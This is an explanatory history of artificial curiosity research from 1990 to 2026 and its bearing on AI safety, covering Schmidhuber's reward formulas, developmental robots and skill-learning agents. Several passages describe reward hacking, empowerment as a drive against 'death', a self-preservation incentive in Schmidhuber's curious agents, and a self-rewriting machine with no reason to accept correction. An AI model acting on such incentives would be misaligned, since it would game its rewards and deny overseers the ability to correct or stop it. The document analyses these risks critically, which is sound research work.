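# Artificial curiosity research and AI safety, 1990–2026

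## What artificial curiosity is and what safety researchers worry about

Artificial curiosity is a family of methods that let a machine explore and learn when nobody has given it a task. The machine generates its own reward for encountering things that its model of the world does not yet capture, or for learning to predict them. Researchers have built such machines since 1990, at first in small simulated worlds and later on humanoid robots and in video games. AI safety research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and that people can still correct or stop. The two subjects overlap because a machine that chooses what to learn, and in some designs what goals to pursue, takes less direction from people than a machine with an assigned task.

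### Where the reward comes from

Nearly all of this work relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most versions discount future rewards, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is above 0 and at most 1. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the agent ordinarily observes only the rewards it receives, not the function that produces them.

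The reward function usually represents a task, such as winning a game. Intrinsic motivation replaces or supplements it with a reward that the agent computes from its own learning or abilities. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that the calculation use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, not hidden facts about the environment. "Intrinsic" describes what goes into the calculation. People still write the formula, so an agent with an intrinsic reward has not chosen its own values.

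A designer might put a small wheeled robot in a room with a bare wall, a ball and a screen that flickers at random. If the designer wants the ball in the doorway, the robot could get one point each time it moves the ball there. But it may roll about for hours before it scores, and until then it has nothing to learn from. The designer could instead drop the task and reward the robot for every error it makes in predicting its next camera image. The robot would stop getting reward from the wall after a few glances, and from the ball once it could predict how the ball rolls. Because random flicker is unpredictable, the screen would keep producing reward, and the robot would learn to park in front of it.

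A robot rewarded for learning progress, the rate at which its predictions or skills improve, has no reason to keep watching the screen. Its prediction errors there never fall, so it gets no reward, but it keeps getting rewarded for playing with the ball as long as practice helps. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who built the earliest curious agents, makes the same point in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He describes a camera in a dark room and another facing white noise, and considers both views boring because they leave nothing to learn.

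Many curious agents also have a task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual formula for their reward, r = r^e + ηr^i, where r^e is the reward from the environment, r^i is the curiosity bonus, and η is a weight that the designer can shrink during training. If the weight never shrinks, the bonus may pull the trained agent away from the best way of doing the task. Curiosity here is a means of finding rare rewards, and people still specify what they want through r^e, whereas an agent with r^i alone has no specified task to be judged against.

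### Four lines of research

Schmidhuber explains curiosity as a drive for compression progress. The agent stores everything it has observed, keeps improving a program that compresses this history, and gets a reward for each bit an improvement saves. He proposes that the same drive motivates science, art, music and jokes.

In developmental robotics, researchers try to have robots acquire skills step by step, as infants do, without a fixed list of tasks. They borrow from child psychology and often test their ideas on physical robots. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) describe an early case in which a Sony robot dog explored a playroom by choosing among ready-made behaviours according to its learning progress.

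Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. Formally, it is the maximum information that the agent's actions can carry to its later observations. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own even when they have no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available. The robot in the room has more empowerment beside the ball, which it can push several ways, than wedged in a corner. The flickering screen adds none because nothing the robot does affects it. Empowerment is a form of intrinsic motivation but not, strictly, curiosity. Salge and colleagues note that it gives an agent no reason to investigate a place it barely knows if it already has many options there.

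An autotelic agent invents, selects and pursues its own goals. Colas and colleagues take the word from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a compact description, such as "ball against the wall", paired with a function that measures the agent's progress towards it. The agent practises until it can reach the goal reliably. Much of this work aims at open-ended learning, which produces new skills, goals or artefacts with no fixed end point.

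### What can go wrong

Safety researchers use the word alignment for the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. One obstacle is a misspecified goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because nothing in the reward concerns vases. Similar harm can follow from an intrinsic reward for learning progress, even if learning progress is exactly what the designer wanted. Vases, pets and people affect that reward only as things to learn about, so the robot can earn reward by dropping a vase whose fall it cannot yet predict.

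Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward measure in a way its designer did not intend. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that shuts its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess, and another that makes messes because it earns reward for cleaning them up. They add that some physical device has to compute any reward, so a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with the device. The robot that stays in front of the flickering screen is a harmless example of reward hacking, and curiosity researchers had to deal with this problem long before most of them had heard the term.

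An agent can cause harm while exploring even when its goal is right. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot, which should try out ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. This concern bears on curiosity more directly than any other, since curiosity methods are designed to choose which experiments an agent tries.

Instrumental convergence is the argument that agents with very different goals will seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), the argument applies to agents that are sufficiently goal-directed. On that reading, a curious agent that plans far ahead has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then learn nothing more. The Sony dog, according to Frank and colleagues,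 optimised only the reward it expected at the next step, so it had no use for long-term means. Empowerment is a special case because influence is itself the reward, so the agent needs no further goal to seek it. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, and they count it as a merit of the theory that maximising empowerment gives a natural "drive for death aversion".

The last concern is loss of human control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining it. Human control is related to alignment but separate from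 it. Uuk and colleagues observe that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that strong enough safeguards might also control a system that is not aligned at all.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of general-purpose AI, covering models released up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They gave reward hacking and self-preservation the same grade, and no study scored well on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment. The models in those studies are now well behind the most advanced ones. The studies also concern general-purpose systems, so they offer only indirect evidence about robots that learn from curiosity.

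### Three things that share two words

When curiosity researchers write "control", they usually mean environment control, an agent's ability to affect its surroundings. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes the 2005 definition of empowerment as "how much control or influence" an agent has. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still uses the word this way, describing empowerment as a search for parts of the environment that the agent's policy can control. Searching this literature for "control" will therefore turn up many papers unrelated to human supervision.

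In robotics, "safe" usually means that nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Frank and colleagues had a curious agent control the iCub, a humanoid robot, and placed a protective layer between the agent and the motors. The layer runs a geometric model of the robot and computes artificial forces that push its hands away from the table and its joints away from their limits. This protection let the agent try any command. The layer works the same way whatever the agent is trying to learn, so it gives people no control over what the agent tries to learn.

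A third concern is human control, which roboticists have also begun to write about. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, say that highly autonomous robots require people to give up control over what the robots learn, which goals they might pursue and how they carry out their tasks. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people could lose control of their food supply through AI disruption even if no machine had resisted an order.

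Suppose the robot in the room learns to open the door. Its environment control has grown. If it opens the door without crushing anyone's fingers, it is physically safe. Human control depends on whether the robot comes back when someone calls it, which good results on the other two do not guarantee.

### How to tell whether a field ignored a concern

Establishing that curiosity researchers ignored safety, or that safety researchers ignored curiosity, requires reading full texts, since a worry may appear only in a discussion section or a footnote. It also requires checking replies and citations, which show who had read whom. A work treats a concern if it argues about it, tests it or designs against it, while a passing remark is only a mention. Amodei and colleagues treat empowerment, because they examine whether it could measure an agent's influence and explain where it fails. Schmidhuber's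 2008 essay only mentions the danger of curiosity. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent with its tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful and might "kill the cat" without discussing it further.

An author ignores a concern only if they know about it and leave it out where it is relevant. An author who cites work raising the concern probably knows about it, and one who replies to a critic certainly does. Silence alone doesn't show that an author ignored a concern, partly because silence is normal in machine learning. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-eight did not mention any possible negative effect, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it. These were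 short conference papers chosen for their influence, so the result can't be applied to books or essays, but a curiosity paper from those conferences that doesn't mention risk is typical.

Papers also reveal little about what their authors think. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that about three quarters of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those who care about the subject may have been more likely to do so. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that had the opposite result on existential risk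 in particular. The surveys asked different questions, and none singled out people who work on curiosity.

In Field's survey of experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Among academics, the share was 70%. A researcher who doesn't address an argument may therefore not know it, rather than be ignoring it, and nobody writing in 1991 could have answered arguments that appeared years later.

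A paper's failure to mention safety is weak evidence that its writers were unconcerned about it. In the 2020 editorial *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots*, Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues listed the main open problems of their field: how agents should generate goals, represent them, reuse skills, avoid forgetting old ones and learn from social contact. They did not list human control. Six years later the first author, Vieri Giuliano Santucci, co-wrote *Acceptable Misalignment*, arguing that full alignment of such robots is impossible and asking what would make the remaining failures tolerable. He may have changed his mind in between, or he may have been worried all along and thought an editorial on learning methods was the wrong place to say so.

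## 1990–2009: Schmidhuber's curious machines

Schmidhuber began building curious agents at the Technical University of Munich, where he finished his doctorate in 1991. He kept the same basic design for the next two decades. A world model learns to predict what the agent will observe, while a controller picks the actions and receives reward when they lead to something the model has yet to learn. He revised the reward several times, mostly to fix flaws he had found in earlier versions.

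### Reward for prediction error

Artificial curiosity began as a fix for a training method. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber connected two neural networks, a controller and a model. Both were recurrent, meaning that they feed their own activity back into themselves and so can remember earlier events. Some of the controller's inputs represented "pain" or "pleasure", and the controller learned to keep those inputs at values the designer had set. The model learned to predict every input, including pain and pleasure. The program could then trace a predicted pain back through the model to the action that would cause it, and adjust the controller.

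The method could get stuck in what Schmidhuber called deadlock. If the controller settled into repeating one action, the model could not learn what the alternatives would do, so its predictions about them could stay wrong indefinitely. One remedy was to add some randomness to the actions. A more sophisticated one was to give the controller extra reward whenever the model's predictions were wrong.

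Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, described an agent built around this idea. In its simplest form the reward is

r_int(t) = ‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖²

where x(t) is what the agent observes at time t, x̂(t) is what the model predicted, and the double bars measure the distance between them. The "boredom" of the title sets in as the model learns and its errors shrink.

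The two networks compete, since the model learns to reduce the error that the controller learns to increase. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, described this as a minimax game. He argues that generative adversarial networks, pairs of competing networks that became a popular way to generate images, are an application of his 1990 design.

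### The noise trap and learning progress

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) identified why a robot rewarded for prediction error would get stuck in front of a flickering screen. Suppose one pixel of the screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. An agent rewarded for this error would collect 250 points every 1,000 steps without learning anything. It would also get stuck on a process that follows strict rules if those rules were too complicated for its network to learn, because its errors would stay high.

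Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the model's improvement. He added a second predictor, the confidence network, which estimates how large the model's error will be in each situation. After each observation this network updates its estimate, and the controller's curiosity reward is the old estimate minus the new one. For the random pixel, the estimate settles at 0.25 and the reward falls to zero. If the estimate for a rolling ball drops from 0.25 to 0.05 as the model learns, the controller receives a total reward of 0.20, and then the reward stops.

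In a variant, another network predicts how the model's output will change as the model learns. A white pixel raises the model's prediction and a black one lowers it. Over time these changes cancel out, so this network learns to predict no net change and the agent gets no reward for watching.

The controller used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. It could therefore pass through places where it learned nothing to reach one where it expected to learn something. Schmidhuber (2010) illustrates what such an agent can learn in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, using the example of a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, a rule that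 also applies to boxes it has never visited.

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the 1991 experiment in a two-dimensional simulated world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The curious agent reduced its model's error on the predictable reactions up to ten times faster than random search did, because it soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve. This showed that curiosity could save training time, but the comparison didn't include an agent rewarded for raw error, so it did not test whether the new reward avoided the old one's noise trap. The trap remained a theoretical argument until deep reinforcement learning researchers put curious agents in front of noisy screens many years later.

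### Information gain and a betting game

Squared error is a crude measure when the best a model can do is to give probabilities. In 1995 Schmidhuber, with Storck and Hochreiter, replaced it with information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the model's beliefs. If p(x) is the probability the model gave to outcome x before the observation, and q(x) the probability it gives afterwards, the usual formula is

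D = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Suppose the agent thinks a button has a 50% chance of turning on a light, and after trying it thinks the chance is 90%. The gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. For a fair coin the model settles on 50% and stays there, so further tosses bring almost no gain even though each result is unpredictable.

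Schmidhuber reports that this agent also explored better than random search. He also notes that the method can find only statistical regularities. The digits of π pass statistical tests for randomness, although a short program can compute them, so an agent that only counts how often digits occur would treat π as noise.

To find regularities of that kind, an agent needs to be able to write programs. Between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber built a system with two competing modules, which he called the left brain and the right brain. Each could write and modify programs in a general-purpose programming language. The system worked as follows:

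1. One module proposes an experiment, in the form of a program to run, and bets some of its reward on the outcome.
2. The other module either declines or accepts by predicting a different outcome.
3. If it accepts, the system runs the program and the loser pays the winner.

A module earns reward by correctly predicting an outcome that its opponent gets wrong. Once the opponent has learned to predict it too, the bet earns nothing and the module has to find a new one. Neither module can gain, on average, from betting on a fair coin. Running programs also takes time, which lowers the reward a module earns per unit of time, so both do better with experiments that are quick to find and learn from.

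Schmidhuber left more to this system than to his earlier designs. People supplied the programming language, the learning rule and any external reward, but the modules invented the experiments and could decide when to learn. According to Schmidhuber, the system went through several stages of development, reusing simple skills in more complex ones, both with and without external reward. He concedes that its method of maximising reward was not guaranteed in theory to find the best behaviour.

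### Compression progress

In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) put these designs into a common framework. The designer chooses how to score the predictor, and the agent gets reward when learning improves the score. The 1990 agent is a special case whose reward depends only on the old predictor's error on the latest event, on the assumption that improvement will follow.

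Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, then made compression the centre of the theory. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since an agent that can predict most of its observations only needs to store the exceptions. In symbols, the reward for compression progress is

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

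- t counts time steps, and r_int(t+1) is the curiosity reward at step t+1.
- h is the agent's whole history up to step t+1: every observation, action and reward.
- p(t) is the compressor at step t, and p(t+1) is the compressor after more learning.
- C(p, h) is the number of bits it takes to reproduce h exactly using p. It includes the length of the program and the corrections for anything the program predicts wrongly.

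One formula in the 2007 paper reverses the two terms, which would penalize progress. The paper's step-by-step procedure has them in the order above.

For example, suppose a robot has watched a lamp for 1,000 steps. Its compressor is a 40-bit program that records whether the lamp was on or off at each step, using one bit per step, so C(p(t), h) is 1,040 bits. The robot then discovers that the lamp alternates between on and off, with ten exceptions. The program for this rule takes 100 bits. Each exception adds about ten bits, the number needed to pick out one step among 1,000. C(p(t+1), h) is therefore 200 bits, and the robot earns a reward of 840. If it learns nothing more, its next reward is zero, however well it can now predict the lamp. If the lamp had flickered at random, the robot would almost certainly have found no shorter description and earned no reward.

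Both compressors have to encode the same history. If the robot tested the old one on 1,000 steps and the new one on 1,100, the extra data would distort the difference. Schmidhuber also gives a version of C that adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so that halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit.

Testing a compressor on the agent's whole life takes longer as the life goes on. In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote that, as far as he knew, no experiment had used a measure of this kind, and in 2010 he still described the practical systems as looking at only part of the history. The agents he had built were approximations to the theory, and he had built most of them years before he formulated it. His evidence that the theory explains art and humour was informal, largely examples such as his own geometric drawings. *Driven by Compression Progress* proposes experiments in which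 people would report how rewarding they found a pattern while they were learning to predict it, but reports no results. Critics soon offered a counterexample to the theory, in which an agent could earn the curiosity reward without learning about the world.

### Adding pain and pleasure

Schmidhuber didn't intend most of his agents to be purely curious. In the 2006 framework the total reward is

r(t) = g(r_ext(t), r_int(t))

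where g combines the external reward r_ext with the curiosity reward, in the simplest case by adding them up. External reward is negative when the robot bumps into a wall, for instance, and positive when it reaches a goal that a teacher has set. In an interview with Inverse, a news site, Schmidhuber described robots with "hunger" sensors that produce negative numbers when the battery is low and pain sensors that respond when the robot hits a chair or table. Such a robot has to learn to reach the charging station in time without hitting the furniture.

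The same learning algorithm handles both kinds of reward, so the agent treats them as interchangeable. Suppose a designer gives one point for each bit of compression progress and deducts 50 points for a collision. A robot that expects to save 80 bits by finding out how a chair topples can expect a net gain of 30 points from ramming it. If it expects to save only 20 bits the next time, it will leave the chair alone. To prevent the first collision, the designer would have to guess how much the robot could learn from it.

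The designer controlled the agent's behavior mainly through this weighting, which determined what the agent preferred. The designer also chose the sensors, available actions and learning algorithm, which determined what the agent could do and learn. Control through the weighting was limited because a penalty only works for harm that some sensor detects. A robot that senses only its own collisions and battery level cannot detect a broken vase or a frightened child.

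A controller trained with penalties also has to fail in order to learn. Schmidhuber's students Josef Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner used pain signals, without curiosity, to train a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. The controller received separate signals when the cart hit either end of its track and when the pole fell over. In each of five runs, it balanced the pole for more than 30,000 time steps after at most 750 failures. Schmidhuber compares this with an earlier system that had needed more than 7,000 failures to reach about 29,000 steps. But even 750 failures would be too many for a robot that could hurt someone.

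Schmidhuber notes that the weighting between curiosity reward and external reward matters less over time if the agent can run out of things to learn. Curiosity reward then fades, while the need for food or electricity doesn't, so external reward eventually takes over without any adjustment. If there is always more to learn, the weighting stays important for as long as the agent runs.

### The Gödel machine

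Schmidhuber also proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, as an ideal controller for a curious agent. It starts with a set of axioms, an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its software and its utility function, the quantity it is supposed to maximise. The machine changes its code only after proving that, by its current utility function, making the change now is better than continuing to search for alternatives.

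If the utility function is total compression progress, the machine must prove that any rewrite of itself will yield more compression progress. It would replace that goal with obedience to people only if it could prove that obedience would do so. The proof requirement protects the goal from accidental loss as the machine improves itself, but gives the machine no reason to accept a correction if people chose the wrong goal. Schmidhuber discusses the requirement only as a guarantee that rewrites are optimal. He adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "humans will not find one either".

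### Danger, harm and human control in the papers

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* contains nothing about danger, harm, safety or human supervision. The word "control" appears throughout in reference to the controller network. In 1991 Schmidhuber was concerned about wasting training time on things the model had already learned or could not learn. The paper is six pages long and describes an agent in a 100-state simulation, so the omission is weak evidence of his views on more capable machines.

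The "kill the cat" remark in *Driven by Compression Progress* reappears in the appendix of the 2009 version. It was already a standard disclaimer, as Schmidhuber had also used it in the 2006 and 2007 papers. The essay does not discuss safety or human control.

Schmidhuber goes slightly further in his 2010 overview. He uses the word "danger" once, to refer to a model that memorises its data instead of finding patterns in it. He also writes that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent perform worse. In the conclusion he calls harm an "undeniable possibility", but assumes that the environment is "benign enough" and says that experience with the real world arguably supports this assumption. Both passages on harm are about whether curiosity helps an agent collect external reward. The overview does not consider the possibility that the agent will be dangerous to people.

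The same papers contain an argument for self-preservation, although Schmidhuber doesn't present it as a risk. From 2006 he defines the agent's aim as the total reward it can expect before its death, and notes that this allows for extending its life "through appropriate actions". Compression progress is never negative if the agent keeps a new compressor only when it is at least as good as the old one. A longer life can therefore never reduce the total reward of a purely curious agent of this kind, which resembles the argument for instrumental convergence. None of the four papers from 2006 to 2010 discusses what should happen if a person wants to stop the agent. The problem did not arise in the 1991 experiment, where the agent could only move around a small simulated world.

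In 2010 Schmidhuber recommended building curiosity into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and predicted that some of these systems "will become scientists, artists, or comedians". He also thought the human brain's advantage in raw computing power was unlikely to last more than a few decades. His assumption of a benign environment, to which he devoted two sentences, was therefore meant to cover machines far more capable than any he had built.

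## 1998–2013: Developmental robotics and robots without assigned tasks

Schmidhuber tested his reward formulas on simulated agents, but roboticists became interested in curiosity because of a practical problem with physical robots. A robot living among people would need thousands of skills, and nobody can write a separate program or reward function for each. Infants acquire skills without being given a list of tasks, and developmental roboticists set out to build robots that could do the same. By 2003 the field had its own conferences and special journal issues.

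### Tasks unknown at the start

Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, built one of the first developmental robots, SAIL, in the late 1990s. He then joined six other researchers, most of them psychologists or neuroscientists, to argue for a new field. Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2000) made their case to American funding agencies in *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*. The same seven published the argument in *Science* in January 2001, as *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*.

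An engineer normally starts with a task, works out how to represent it and writes a program for it. Weng and colleagues wanted engineers to design a body suited to the robot's surroundings and a general "developmental program" that would start running at the robot's "birth". People would then raise the robot by interacting with it. Because the programmer would not know what those people would teach, the program would have to form its own representations of new skills, learn while the robot was acting, and build hard skills on easier ones, as a child learns to hold a pen before learning to write.

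SAIL was an early example of this. After a person pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could navigate similar corridors on its own using two video cameras. It also learned to recognise toys and reach for them by itself after people showed it the toys and helped its hand to reach them. The article describes these demonstrations but reports no success rates or comparisons with other methods.

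In this programme, the programmer did not know what tasks the robot would do, because Weng and colleagues expected its owners to choose them later and train it, much as an employer trains a new worker. Researchers at Sony's laboratory in Paris went further and let the robot choose what to practise.

### Learning progress, region by region

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, rewarded a robot for learning progress. They first described a flaw in earlier systems, including one by Oudeyer and Kaplan. Those systems measured progress by comparing a robot's current prediction errors with its errors a short while before. For example, the wheeled robot described earlier might have an average error of 0.25 at the flickering screen and 0.01 at the bare wall. When it turns from the screen to the wall, its error drops by 0.24. The system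 counts this as progress although the robot has learned nothing, so the robot would earn reward by switching between activities.

Schmidhuber's 1991 agent avoided this by comparing errors within a single state, which worked in a world of 100 states. A physical robot never gets exactly the same sensor readings twice, so it needs some way of deciding which situations are alike. The Sony algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works this out from experience:

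1. **Record.** After each action the robot stores an example, made up of its sensor readings, its motor settings and the readings that followed.
2. **Split.** All examples start in one region. Once a region holds more than 250, the program cuts it in two along one sensor or motor dimension. It picks the cut that minimises n₁V₁ + n₂V₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples in the two halves and V₁ and V₂ measure how much the outcomes vary within each. The halves therefore tend to contain situations that turn out similarly.
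3. **Predict.** Each region has its own predictor, trained only on that region's examples. In the experiments it simply looked up the most similar past cases.
4. **Measure progress.** After each action the program adds the squared prediction error to the region's list. Learning progress is L = ē(t − τ) − ē(t), where ē is the average of about the last 25 errors, t counts visits to the region, and τ is typically 15. L is positive when errors in that region are falling.
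5. **Choose.** The robot samples some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has the highest L. Every so often it acts at random instead.

If the average error at the ball has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25, the ball's region scores 0.15. The error stays at 0.01 for the wall and 0.25 for the screen, so both score zero and the robot plays with the ball. The random actions keep returning it to neglected regions, where it may find that it can now improve. The paper gives the frequency of random actions as 35% in its description of the algorithm but 15% in its report of the first experiment.

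That experiment used a simulated two-wheeled robot and a toy that responded to sounds. Low notes made the toy move at random, middle notes made it stop, and high notes made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was impossible with low notes, easy with high ones, and learnable with middle ones, where the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels. After 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on high notes and later moved to middle notes. Over 100 runs, it learned the middle-note situations about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random.

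Oudeyer and colleagues also tested a robot that always chose the action with the largest expected error. It spent its time on uninformative situations and learned more slowly than the curious robot. The simulation thus tested the noise trap, which Schmidhuber's 1991 experiment had not done.

### The Playground Experiment

For their main experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, hit or only look at. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg at a chosen angle and strength, and crouch to bite, alone or in combination. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It started with no information about how its movements affected these readings. To register a hit, for example, it had to strike the right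 toy while looking at it.

Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next one. A whole run took the better part of a day. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the dog went through these stages:

- It acted at random and rarely saw, bit or hit anything.
- It stopped biting and hitting and only moved its head.
- It bit in all directions, mostly at empty air.
- It swung its leg, again without looking at the toy it could hit.
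- It looked around one object, moving it in and out of view.
- It bit the toy that it could bite, and often succeeded.
- It hit the toy that it could hit, while looking at it.

Oudeyer and colleagues ran the physical robot several times and saw similar patterns. To collect statistics, they recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model to predict the sensor readings that followed, and ran the algorithm 200 times in that model. All 200 runs reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% reached a period of repeated successful hitting. In 34%, looking came first and the robot went from aimless to well-aimed movements in both biting and hitting. The researchers call 34% high given how many other orders were possible, but they did not calculate how often this pattern would occur by chance.

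The designers did not program the order of the stages, but they heavily influenced it. Turning the head takes two settings, biting takes those two plus one more, and hitting takes the same two plus two more. The dog generally mastered the movements in that order, so the growing complexity of its behaviour partly reflects how the designers had divided up its movements. They also chose the toys and sensors. They did not program the dog to bite anything in particular, but it had few other ways to make progress.

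Oudeyer and colleagues deliberately limited the algorithm to looking one step ahead, because planning for later rewards would have made the effect of the progress measure harder to see. They expected future robots to need such planning, since situations that offer progress are often several steps away. They don't discuss how such planning could give a robot a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Skills built from surprises

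In the United States, Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, already wanted agents to build up skills that they could use later for tasks nobody had yet set. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which he wrote with Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez, describes a method for doing this. Each skill is an "option", a kind of subroutine with a rule for acting, a set of situations in which it can start, and a condition for stopping. One option can call another, so an agent can build complex skills from simple ones.

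The agent lives in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The designers specified in advance that changes in light and sound were "salient". The first time the agent happens to turn on the light, it creates an option for doing so and starts learning a model of that option's effects. When a salient event occurs, the agent receives

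r_int = τ[1 − P(s′|s)]

where s is the situation before the event, s′ the situation after it, P(s′|s) the probability that the option's model gave to that outcome, and τ a constant, unrelated to the τ in the Sony algorithm. With τ = 1, a light that the model gave a 20% chance of coming on brings a reward of 0.8. Once practice has raised the estimate to 95%, the reward is 0.05 and the agent spends more of its time on other events. This formula rewards surprise instead of progress, so it is open to the noise trap.

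The monkey makes frightened sounds only when the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. An agent starting from scratch needs 14 actions to make this happen. It must turn the light on to find the right block, start the music, turn the light off again, and kick the ball into the bell. Singh and colleagues gave two agents an external reward each time the monkey cried out. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the agent that also had the intrinsic reward learned the task much faster, because it had already practised the parts.

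The experiment was a clear success as a test of learning, though in a very simple world. It also shows how little the reward formula takes into account. The agent gets the same kind of reward for the monkey's unexpected cry of fright as for an unexpected light, and would even if the monkey were alive.

European researchers studied how robots learn skills in the IM-CLeVeR project (Intrinsically Motivated Cumulative Learning Versatile Robots), which Gianluca Baldassarre coordinated from Rome between 2009 and 2013. Schmidhuber's laboratory took part, and the collaboration produced the curious iCub with a protective layer around its motors. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning Systems* (Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2013) introduced a book that sorted intrinsic motivations into three classes, based on novelty, prediction and competence.

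Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Functions and mechanisms of intrinsic motivations*, argued that these motivations serve mainly to build a repertoire of skills, and that knowledge is secondary. A robot may accurately predict where a ball will roll after each push and still be unable to put it in the doorway. They suggested that knowledge-based rewards help animals discover which skills are available, while competence-based rewards help them decide which one to practise. Rewarding competence, measured as progress towards goals, later led to autotelic agents.

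### Teachers, toys and praise

Developmental roboticists wrote a lot about the people around their robots, mostly as teachers. SAIL received the most direct guidance. A "robot-sitter" let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button to encourage or discourage what it did. Weng and colleagues wrote in an article that such robots would become smarter "under our human supervision". The buttons let people influence what the robot learned, but they worked by shaping its later behaviour, which left room for reward hacking. The article doesn't discuss what should happen if the robot learns the wrong lesson.

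Singh and colleagues described the teacher's influence as less direct. In their account, the part of an agent that produces reward belongs to its "internal environment", as it does in an animal's brain. A pat on the head or a word of praise is a stimulus that affects learning only if the internal environment turns it into reward. So a teacher can influence what the agent learns only if the agent's designers have built in a response to teaching.

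Infants' independence from adults was one reason Oudeyer and colleagues took them as a model. They wrote that adults help by arranging a child's surroundings, but "this is just a help", and that children need not learn the tasks adults suggest. They added that anyone who has played with a baby knows how hard it is to interest it in a chosen toy when other toys are around. The researchers compared "progress niches", their term for the situations that offer a robot the most progress, with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of activities just beyond a child's present ability. Adults can offer activities in that range, but whether one of them is a progress niche depends on the child.

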